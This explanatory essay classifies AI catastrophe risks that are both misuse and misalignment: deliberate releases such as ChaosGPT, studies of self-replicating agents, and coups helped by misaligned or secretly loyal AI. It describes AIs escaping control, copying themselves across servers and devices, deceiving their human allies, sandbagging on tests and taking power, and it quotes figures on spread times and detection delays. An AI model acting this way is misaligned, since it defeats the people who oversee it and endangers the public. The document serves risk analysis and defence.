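# Deliberately released AI and human-AI alliances: classifying and counting risks that are both misuse and misalignment

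## Misuse, misalignment and the cases that are both

Researchers usually sort the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by their source. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, and misalignment means that the system itself pursues goals nobody meant it to have. Many scenarios fit one category, but some require both a person who chooses harm or power and an AI that no one controls.

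Two invented cases will serve as examples. In the first, a man with a grudge against the world rents computing power, starts an AI agent on it, gives it a little money and instructs it to wipe out humanity. He keeps no way to stop it. Over the next year the agent earns more money, copies itself to machines he doesn't know about, and sets off an epidemic that kills nearly everyone, including him.

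In the other case, a general wants to rule a country whose army already runs its supply lines and drones through an AI system. With the system's help, the general takes the capital in one night and needs the agreement of hardly any soldiers. The system has had aims of its own from the start, which neither its makers nor the general noticed. Eight months later, when it runs enough of the country's weapons and factories, it removes the general and keeps power for itself.

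Both disasters required a person and an AI. Nobody would have started the agent without the man, who could not have acted on his grudge without it. The general could not have taken the capital without the AI, and the AI needed somebody with rank to put the army at its disposal. The causal facts alone therefore do not identify a single culprit, and whether to name the person or the AI depends on what the answer will be used for.

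### The terms

Misuse is harm from AI that the people directing the AI wanted or knowingly accepted. Knowingly accepted harm includes deaths caused by a ruler who would rather nobody died but expects deaths and goes ahead anyway. It does not include harm caused by mere carelessness.

Misalignment means an AI pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend, which can happen without anyone wishing for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the goal people set is a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that its answers were correct, but did not make it more accurate. In other cases, the system learns the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin,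 the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Whether an AI is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. Under the *International AI Safety Report*, these can be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The man's agent does exactly what its user wanted but goes against everything its makers wanted, which is one reason his case is hard to classify.

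The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as AI that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. It defines "superintelligence" as AI that can do any cognitive work far better than humans can.

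A rogue AI is an AI system that no person or organization controls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the narrower term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

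The terms "rogue" and "misaligned" are easy to confuse, but the two invented cases show the difference. The man's agent is rogue from its first hour because he cannot stop it, yet it pursues the goal he gave it. The general's AI is misaligned from its first day but becomes visibly rogue only when the general tries to give it an order and it does not carry it out.

Both are mixed cases, which are routes to harm that involve a human wrongdoer and an AI outside human control. The man carried out a deliberate release, which means knowingly starting an autonomous AI that one cannot control, or does not intend to control, afterwards. The general entered a human-AI alliance, in which people and a misaligned AI help each other gain power, whether or not the people know the AI's aims.

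### Tools and agents

The split between misuse and misalignment works well when the AI is a tool. If a hacker asks a chatbot for help attacking a power grid, the hacker picks the target, reads the answers and decides what to do with them, and the attack ends if the hacker gives up. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the danger in misuse comes from the human's intention, and the system may work just as its designers planned, while misalignment arises even though the humans mean well.

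The split is also useful in practice because misuse and misalignment call for different defenses. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harms, separates them by whether the user or the AI has bad intent. A developer can defend against a bad user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who has access, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model against theft. To defend against a bad AI, the developer tries to supervise training well enough that the model does not acquire the wrong goals. In case that fails, the developer also limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

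However, these descriptions differ both in whether a human means harm and in whether the AI stays under control. Good intentions and a controlled AI give ordinary use. Misuse, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes it, combines bad intentions with an AI that works as planned, while misalignment combines good intentions with an AI that does not. Neither label covers the fourth combination, bad intentions with an AI out of control. This gap hardly matters for tools like hammers, which do nothing after their owners put them down.

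In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) contrast hammers, toasters and toothbrushes with AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of open-ended goals. They warn that people could build agents with dangerous goals, as an open-source project called ChaosGPT tried to do in 2023. The human may contribute only the first instruction, leaving the AI to make the plan, get the money and choose the means. An investigator who arrived six months later might find nothing to distinguish this agent from one that had turned against well-meaning owners. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly observes in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the two processes look alike in many ways except at the very beginning.

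Well-known overviews therefore classify the same case differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put deliberate release under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, although they call the released system a rogue AI and have a separate category for rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report* also discusses people who direct an AI to undermine human control, whether out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or attachment to a particular system. It covers them in its section on loss of control, which is in the part on malfunctions rather than the part on malicious use.

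Shah and colleagues write that their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example, which is close to the general's case, is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. They advise applying the defenses from both areas. Such combinations need not be rare. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) called an outcome that requires both a misuser and a misaligned AI "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

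Applying both sets of defenses is sensible advice for an engineer, but it does not help someone estimate what percentage of the danger comes from misuse.

### Dividing a probability among sources

To divide risk by source, a forecaster starts with the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and splits it among causes so that the parts add up to the whole. Suppose that chance is 20 in 100. Of those 20 points, 12 come from misaligned AI with no human wrongdoer, 4 from wrongdoers who keep control of their AI, and 4 from mixed cases. If the forecaster counts the mixed cases as misalignment, misuse makes up 4 of the 20 points, or 20 percent of the risk. If the forecaster counts them as misuse, misuse makes up 40 percent, even though none of the estimates have changed. Counting them as both gives misuse 40 percent and misalignment 80 percent, so the shares no longer add up to 100.

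People also easily confuse misuse's share of the total risk with its probability. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and attributes a tenth of that to misuse gives a misuse catastrophe a probability of 5 percent. Someone who puts the total at 5 percent and attributes 60 percent of that to misuse arrives at 3 percent. The first person thinks a misuse catastrophe is more likely than the second person does, despite calling misuse a minor part of the problem.

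In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). It asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin interprets the median answers as giving around 40 percent to war, misuse and "other" combined. "Other" alone had a median of 20 percent. Respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale that went up to 7. The answers also predate today's AI agents. A respondent thinking of somebody like the man with the grudge could have counted him under misuse, an AI takeover or "other".

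These rough numbers are mostly meant for ranking problems. Clarke and colleagues wanted to help set priorities for further work. Martin scored scenarios from 1 to 10 on how likely they were and, separately, on how likely they were to end in existential catastrophe. He admits that the scores rest on intuition, but he hoped the analysis would inform decisions such as which capabilities AI companies should agree not to build and which customers they should turn away.

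The headings also affect funding and rules. Casper and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, arrange their research priorities by policy area to guide research funding, standards and international coordination. Under cyber misuse, they list monitoring groups of agents to detect and shut down coordinated campaigns. Under loss of control, they list tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may hide its misalignment. Such monitoring might have caught the man's agent, but the general's army needed the tests, so a funder who relied on the headings alone could easily fund the wrong one.

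AI risks have no standard set of categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists earlier schemes with two, three, four and six categories, and one that sorts cases by agency and covers the relationship between a human and an AI.

Alignment pessimists, who think that whoever builds AI far more capable than humans will very probably fail to control it, assign the smallest share of the risk to misuse. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A catastrophe of misuse requires an AI that obeys the misuser at least well enough. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), nobody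 can use a superhuman AI to set up a dictatorship if it does not act on that person's goals. If no one can make a superintelligence obey, a would-be dictator and a well-meaning laboratory would both lose control of it, so the dictator's bad intentions add little to the total risk. A critical review in Lawfare says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters for misuse because people can do harm with weaker systems in the meantime.

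### Judging a mixed case

Judging such a case starts with the facts. For the man, they include what he told the agent, whether he could have stopped it, and whether it was capable of what followed or only tried. For the general, they include what each side contributed to the coup, whether either could have succeeded alone, and whether the general had any warning of the AI's aims. Many disputes over labels are about facts like these, so a definition can't settle them.

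The next step is to choose a classification rule, which decides whether the case counts as misuse, misalignment or both. The man's case is misuse if the rule is based on what the humans wanted, but misalignment if it is based on whether anybody still controlled the AI when the deaths began. The person judging should choose and state the rule before counting, and apply it to every scenario, because the choice of rule alone doubled the forecaster's misuse share above.

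The last step is to check what the count leaves out, such as measures that could have prevented the deaths. Suppose the man ran his agent on a commercial model. The company might have trained the model to refuse the instruction, or noticed the instruction and closed his account. Either step could have saved everyone, however the deaths would have been classified. A ministry that sees only a small figure under misuse may decide not to pay for such measures.

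## Assessing a deliberate release: ChaosGPT in 2023 and AI agents in 2026

The man with the grudge is fictional, but in April 2023 a real person gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT much the same instruction and posted a video of the result on YouTube. ChaosGPT harmed nobody, but the video showed each step it took, so the case is a good starting point for working out what a dangerous release would require and how many of those requirements a person could meet by the end of 2026.

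### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns a language model into an agent by prompting it repeatedly. The user enters a name, a character and some goals for the agent, and the program prompts the model for a plan and a first action, such as a web search. The program carries out the action, saves the result in files that serve as a memory, and prompts the model for the next action based on the goals and the results so far.

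Auto-GPT normally waited for the user to approve each action, but it had a "continuous mode" that skipped this step. Its developers warned that in this mode it could run forever or do things the user would not have authorized. ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, its user described it as a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people and become immortal.

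The agent began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract people interested in such things. It then started another agent to do more research on weapons, but this helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the helper into ignoring its programming, but failed and went back to searching Google by itself.

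The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT also concluded that it needed more power to get such a bomb, and that it should gain this power by manipulating people, but only within the law. It chose Twitter for this, and announced there that humans were destructive and selfish and had to be eliminated. When Vice covered the experiment, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

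The Decoder, writing during the experiment, identified the model behind ChaosGPT as GPT-3.5, though some retellings connect it with the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. ChaosGPT started a helper but got no help from it, although some retellings credit it with recruiting other AIs. Vice reported that the helper also ran on GPT-3.5. If both reports are right, the same model accepted the goal of destroying humanity in one role and refused to research weapons in another.

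ChaosGPT never became a rogue AI. It reached GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's servers, so the user could have stopped it by closing a program, and OpenAI could have stopped it by canceling an account. It was at most an attempted release, and even that is doubtful, because someone who posts a YouTube video of asking an AI to destroy humanity may only want to entertain viewers.

### The conditions for a catastrophe

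For a release to end in catastrophe, someone has to be willing to set a dangerous agent running and have access to a capable model whose safeguards are missing or removable. The agent has to pursue a plan for weeks or months and recover when parts of the plan fail. It has to survive people's attempts to stop it, probably by spreading to machines that its releaser does not own. It also needs a way to kill or overpower enormous numbers of people.

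ChaosGPT had a willing user and a model that played the role it was given, but it failed at planning. When it found out that an enormous bomb existed, it only tweeted about it. It had no weapon, and losing one account would have ended it. Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as no more than a warning because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

An attempt must meet every condition to end in catastrophe, so its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each of planning, survival and mass harm. Its chance of succeeding at all three is 1 in 1,000. But all three chances depend on the model's capability. If a better model raises each to 1 in 2, the combined chance becomes 1 in 8, which is 125 times as high. An assessment of this risk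 can therefore go out of date within one generation of models.

### Reasons to release an AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three motives for a deliberate release. Some people want to do harm. Others believe AI ought to succeed humanity as the next stage of evolution, and that holding it back is a mistake. Others sympathize with AI systems and might want to free them. Based on ChaosGPT, curiosity seems to be a fourth motive, since some people will give an agent a terrible goal just to see what it does.

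States and criminals have more practical reasons to release an agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Palisade Research, points out that self-spreading agents could help such groups gather intelligence, evade sanctions or keep access to hacked computers while defenders try to remove them. A government might also value an agent that is hard to trace back to it. Others might want an agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and sends them the profit.

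Only some of these people want to lose control of the AI. A person who hopes that AI will replace humanity has no use for an off switch. A government or a criminal would rather keep one, because an agent that nobody can recall might attack its owner's allies or stop sending money. They would give up control only in return for something, such as being able to deny responsibility. The groups with the most money and skill therefore have the most reason to keep control of their agents, while those who would gladly give it up are more likely to be individuals with few resources. Cheap and capable models weaken this protection by reducing the resources an individual needs.

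The motive also affects whether a release counts as misuse. If a man launches a money-making agent that he cannot stop, expecting it to cheat people, the fraud is misuse because he knowingly accepted it. If the agent then shuts down a hospital's computers to collect a ransom and patients die, an investigator has to find out whether the man foresaw anything of that kind. His messages before the launch would be better evidence than the agent's behavior afterwards.

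### Access, safeguards and planning

ChaosGPT depended on a company's servers, but an agent released in 2026 does not have to. Developers publish the weights of many capable models, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on a private or rented machine. The developer then cannot cut off access by closing an account. The smaller open-weight models that succeeded in the experiments by Air and colleagues run on a single A100, a data-center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

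Safeguards inside such models slow a releaser down only a little. The largest open-weight model in the study, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, refused in 77 of 124 runs when the researchers told it to break into a machine and copy itself. A smaller Qwen model never refused in 31 runs. Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and note that anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. Commercial models were also inconsistent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. However, the companies that run these models have other ways to intervene.

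AI agents have become much better at planning since ChaosGPT. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. But the man's agent worked for a year against people who would have stopped it if they had known. The experiments on copying lasted only hours, so we can't tell from them whether a current agent would keep to a plan for a year, or lose track of it after a week and spend its money on something useless.

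### Copying in tests

Researchers have tested spreading more thoroughly than the other conditions. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI's ability to copy itself from its inclination to do so. In tests of this ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models' scores rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. The lack of spontaneous attempts is somewhat reassuring about the risk of an AI choosing to escape, but not about deliberate release, because the releaser can tell the AI to spread.

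A releaser also spares the AI one of the hardest steps, obtaining its own weights. A model trying to escape the company that built it would have to steal or recreate them, whereas someone who releases an open-weight model has already downloaded them.

In the easiest tests, the AI already has access to the machine where it must install its copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave this task to 32 models at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each model had ten attempts and no step-by-step guidance, and an attempt counted only if the copy ran separately and responded to queries. Eleven models could do it. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion.

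Air and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the AI to break into a server with a security flaw and then set up a complete working agent there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 percent, and GPT-5 never succeeded. Because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, these models installed copies of a Qwen model instead of themselves.

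The open-weight models did copy themselves. The best of them, with only 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 percent of runs, as often as GPT-5.4. In a separate trial, the same model spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene again.

A group from the University of Toronto and other institutions got similar results with a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 to choose its attacks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, it succeeded about 80 percent of the time at finding weaknesses, 53 percent at exploiting them and 88 percent at copying itself with ready-made tools the researchers had given it. These rates multiply to about 37 percent for a whole attack. But other copies of the worm can retry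 a machine that the first failed to infect. If the tries were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 75 percent of the time.

The break-in tests used expensive chips, which limits where such an agent could run. At Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether cheap household devices would work instead. The company's researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

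The researchers tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only one of the open-weight models to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

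### Survival outside the laboratory

An agent that can copy itself in a test might still not last long outside it. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying onto new machines, and persisting there for long periods. The break-in experiments provide good evidence on copying but very little on persistence.

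The targets in these experiments were easy. Each server in the Palisade study had a single simple flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally add, and the researchers told the AI where to find it. An agent on the open internet would have to look for servers it can reach, with a flaw it can exploit and powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main obstacle, since only a small fraction of servers have such chips.

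Anthropic's study drew a similar objection. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, complained that the target machines required no login and that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread. The first complaint is serious because breaking in is a large part of the difficulty. The second matters less for a deliberate release, because the releaser would give the same instruction.

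Defenders would have a fair chance of noticing a large model being copied to a server and run there. The biggest Qwen model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes, and running it puts an unusual load on a server's chips. But companies that work with AI routinely make large transfers, and Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. In 10 days, an agent that kept finding suitable machines could make at least 240 copies one after another.

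Household devices are easier to break into, and there are far more of them. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, has infected over two million, mostly off-brand TV boxes. But Stanciuc reports that a network that large would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-center chips (H100s). Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices in the Palisade study. A releaser with a modest amount of money could therefore rent the same power, so the main benefit to the agent of spreading to TV boxes would be protection against being switched off. The agent would also spread slowly, taking a day or more for each copy, and internet providers could detect large files passing between devices that don't normally exchange data.

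In late 2026, a released agent has to trade speed against the risk of being shut down. On data-center chips it can work fast, but their owner may check what is running on them. On TV boxes it would be hard to get rid of, but at the speed Anthropic measured, it would need more than 40 minutes to write a 1,000-word plan. Even so, Anthropic recommends both making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

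In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, independent experts were more concerned about criminals automating familiar hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control by itself. That ranking seems right for the next few years, but a criminal who starts a self-spreading agent and then loses track of it would cause both problems.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent could get the means to kill on a mass scale. An agent that controlled many computers could steal money or disrupt power and water supplies, but to cause an epidemic it would also need a laboratory, materials and somebody to handle them. The man's agent would have had to hire or persuade people to do this work, or trick them into it. An assessment of a release should therefore look for this human help as well as for copies of the software. A supplier of biological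 materials may have a better chance of stopping the agent than someone trying to delete it from thousands of machines.

### A forecast for November 2026

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, from May 2025, is one of the few scenarios about released AI that contain numbers anyone can check. It is an alternative to AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In this version, a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people run the model without adequate safeguards, and others deliberately release it with a mission, orders to replicate and some starting cryptocurrency.

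By November 2026 in this scenario, about 100,000 copies are running outside human control. About 70,000 exist to make money, 20,000 wage cyberwarfare with state resources, and 7,000 have miscellaneous goals. The remaining 3,000 have destructive goals. A few of these come from people who wanted to see what would happen if they told an AI to end humanity, as with ChaosGPT, and others come from people who gave that instruction seriously.

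November 2026 has passed without public evidence of anything on this scale. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI agents had broken out of containment and into outside systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) covers the agents that reached the internet that summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there. Those agents got out of control during their developers' work, and nobody had released them to do harm.

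The scenario was more accurate about what AI would be able to do. In it, the first AI capable of replicating without human control appears in early 2026, and an open-weight equivalent appears about six months later. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed open-weight models breaking into easy targets and copying themselves. The predicted population did not appear. One likely reason is that real targets are harder to break into than those. Another is that people who want to profit from AI agents can already do so while keeping control of them.

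The lack of reports is weaker evidence of absence for the money-makers than for the destructive agents, because an agent that makes money has reason to avoid attention. The count also depends on a loose definition of "rogue", since many of the 70,000 money-makers still follow instructions from the people who launched them and send them their earnings. If those people can also stop them, these agents are not rogue by the definition used here. Anyone checking the forecast must first decide whether to count them.

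The 3 percent figure is a share of surviving agents, and it also understates the share of releases with malicious intent. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, governments hunt the destructive agents first, while the money-making agents multiply faster because they can pay for more computing power. Nor would 3,000 destructive copies mean 3,000 malicious people, since one person's agent could have produced all of them.

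Even these 3,000 do limited damage at this stage of the scenario. They hack about as well as human professionals, most of their attacks on infrastructure fail, and they cannot give terrorists meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. When a terrorist group later gets hold of a much stronger model, the group still needs several months to develop a pathogen because its equipment is outdated and its laboratory work is limited.

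### Many people with a small chance each

A single person could start a release, which is not true of most other routes to catastrophe. The number of people who could do so therefore matters a great deal, even if hardly anyone would. Suppose each of n capable actors independently has a probability p of attempting a catastrophic release in a given year. The probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

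Let p be 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and suppose that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. Each actor then has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the same formula gives the chance that at least one of them does.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
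| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

A quicker method is to multiply the chance of at least one attempt by the chance that an attempt succeeds. With 100 actors, this gives the same answer. With 10,000, it gives 0.63 percent instead of 1 percent because it counts only one attempt in years that have several. With 100,000, the correct answer is nearly ten times higher than the quick method's.

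When only a few well-funded laboratories could build a dangerous agent, the caution of their staff offered real protection. As capable open-weight models move onto cheaper hardware, more people can build one. Past a certain point, someone is almost certain to try to release one deliberately, and safety then depends on the attempts failing. ChaosGPT fits this pattern, since somebody told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity soon after it became freely available.

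The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but their decisions are linked because they all depend on the same few models. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 no suitable model is available and nobody tries. In the remaining year a model leaks, and each of 10,000 actors has a 1 in 100 chance of using it for a catastrophic release. Averaged over the century, p is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one attempt in any given year is 1 percent instead of 63 percent, with about 100 attempts expected in the bad year. An observer could learn almost nothing about how bad that year would be from the quiet years before it.

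The attempts do not succeed or fail independently either. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding by luck, the 100 attempts in the bad year have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one catastrophe. But the 1 percent could instead reflect a forecaster's doubt about whether the model is capable of causing a catastrophe at all. In that case all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of catastrophe that year is only 1 percent. Estimates of the success rate often mix luck and doubt, so anyone who multiplies such an estimate by a large number of actors should first ask the forecaster which it reflects.

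One attempt also changes the chance of another. A widely watched video can inspire imitators, while a public failure can lead companies and governments to block the method it used. Capable actors differ in p. As models get cheaper, the new actors are no longer laboratory staff vetted by an employer, so the average p may rise along with n.

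## Assessing an alliance between people and a misaligned AI

A man who releases an agent may do nothing more after his first instruction, but the general in the other invented case works with his AI system for months, and for most of that time they need each other. Assessing an alliance therefore means tracking how the relationship changes and working out when the AI would start to do better without its human allies.

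### What each side contributes

A misaligned AI may be able to plan a coup, but it can't hold the rank of general, so it has a reason to seek human allies. A person can own a company, sign a contract, sit in a cabinet or get past the guard at an arms depot, and soldiers and officials are used to taking orders from whoever holds the right office. An AI that tried to get any of this in its own name would attract attention at once. In return, the AI can offer its allies planning, technical skill and an enormous amount of labor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research institute Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working around the clock.

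The labor matters because the usual obstacle to a coup is the number of people who have to go along with it. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explained this in *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Either way, the leader needs many helpers, and some will have scruples or worry about ending up on the losing side.

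Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coup plotters' main task is to convince the armed forces that they have already won. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce their victory, or call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers can't find out that they agree.

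In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Davidson thinks 10 percent of a country's military AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers such a coup possible even in established democracies, where the loyalty of soldiers has made military coups very rare.

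The general's coup needed both him and the AI, but his contribution loses its value sooner. The AI's labor is useful every day, whereas his rank matters mainly until the AI controls the machines. After that, his rank is useful only for dealing with people who still respect it.

### What the allies know

A general who uses a misaligned AI to take power may not know that he is in an alliance, because he thinks the AI is just a very good tool. Forethought describes how people who don't realize they have failed to align an AI might use it in a coup, and might well hold power for a time before the AI seized it for itself. It also notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned. Somebody who already commands an army or runs a company has a lot to lose, so most allies with real power will probably be people who believe they are in control.

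Others might know the AI's goals and help it anyway. A politician facing prison could decide to gamble on an AI's promise of a tenth of the world's wealth. Such people know the risk they are taking, and they can bargain with the AI over terms. The general never bargains because he doesn't realize there is anyone to bargain with.

Sympathizers want the AI to be free and may ask for nothing in return. An engineer who thinks a model is suffering, or that it deserves to run its own affairs, might copy its weights to a machine outside the company. An engineer with the right password is more useful than a general to an AI trying to escape from a laboratory, because the escape depends on access rather than military power.

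What people know can also change during the alliance. Suppose that in the fifth month the general catches the system lying to him about where it has sent a shipment of weapons. He can't report it because he has committed treason, and he has dismissed the officers who might have helped him shut it down. If he says nothing, he knowingly accepts a risk that he had not seen when he took the capital. An investigator should therefore record when each person learned of each risk, because the general may have been deceived on the night of the coup but aware of the danger months later.

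### Secret loyalties

Forethought distinguishes two ways for AI systems to be loyal to a plotter. A singularly loyal system openly puts one person's orders first. For example, a head of state might argue that, as commander-in-chief, they should have final authority over military robots, and in an international crisis people might rush ahead without deciding what the robots should do if an order is illegal. A secretly loyal system appears to serve its institution or the law but works for somebody else.

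The heads of AI companies are in the best position to create secret loyalties. In the sequence that worries Forethought most, a chief executive replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors. Years later, an army buys robots designed by one of these systems. The army's inspectors may test the robots carefully, but the tampering happened long before the inspection, and the systems being tested have been preparing to pass it.

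All this is easier for people who have sole access to the best AI. A company far ahead of its rivals may also be the only organization able to check its own products properly. Its leaders could order a model to do badly on tests of its abilities, so that outsiders would not know how far ahead the company was.

Forethought illustrates the danger with a story set in 2030. Nathan Reeves, who runs a government project to build superintelligence, has replaced his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. His AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. Outside testers find nothing wrong, and the military deploys drones and tanks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

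In the story, the adviser is loyal to Reeves. If it had instead had aims of its own and designed the new systems to serve them, Reeves would have seen exactly the same things until the last scene. Checking whether the systems obeyed him would not have revealed the difference, because a misaligned system waiting for its chance would obey him too. The engineers who might have looked inside had gone, and the adviser had provided the systems doing the inspections. The secrecy Reeves relied on to protect himself from the Pentagon would also have helped the adviser hide its aims from him.

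Researchers have already built early versions of the necessary technology, including "sleeper agents", which are models trained to hide a goal until they get a signal to act on it. In its April 2025 report, Forethought judged this sort of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects both to change as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, though it also expects detection methods to improve.

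### From the first offer to the break

An AI can start an alliance through its advice, by being most helpful when a person's plans would put more machines under the AI's control. It need not propose a bargain or reveal that it wants anything. The person can also make the first move, as the general did by asking for a plan to take the capital. The discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the post in which Forethought's researchers announced their report, includes the argument that misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering greedy people ways to increase their own power while gaining influence itself. Each person who accepts weakens the united opposition that could have stopped the AI.

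The same strategy could work against AI systems. If several of them have different aims, one might get a better deal by exposing the others to the authorities, and a government has courts and money to back its offers. This is a reason to think a world with many AI systems would be safer than one with a single system. But the strategy works only if the people who receive an accusation can tell whether it is true, which becomes harder as the systems become more capable than those people.

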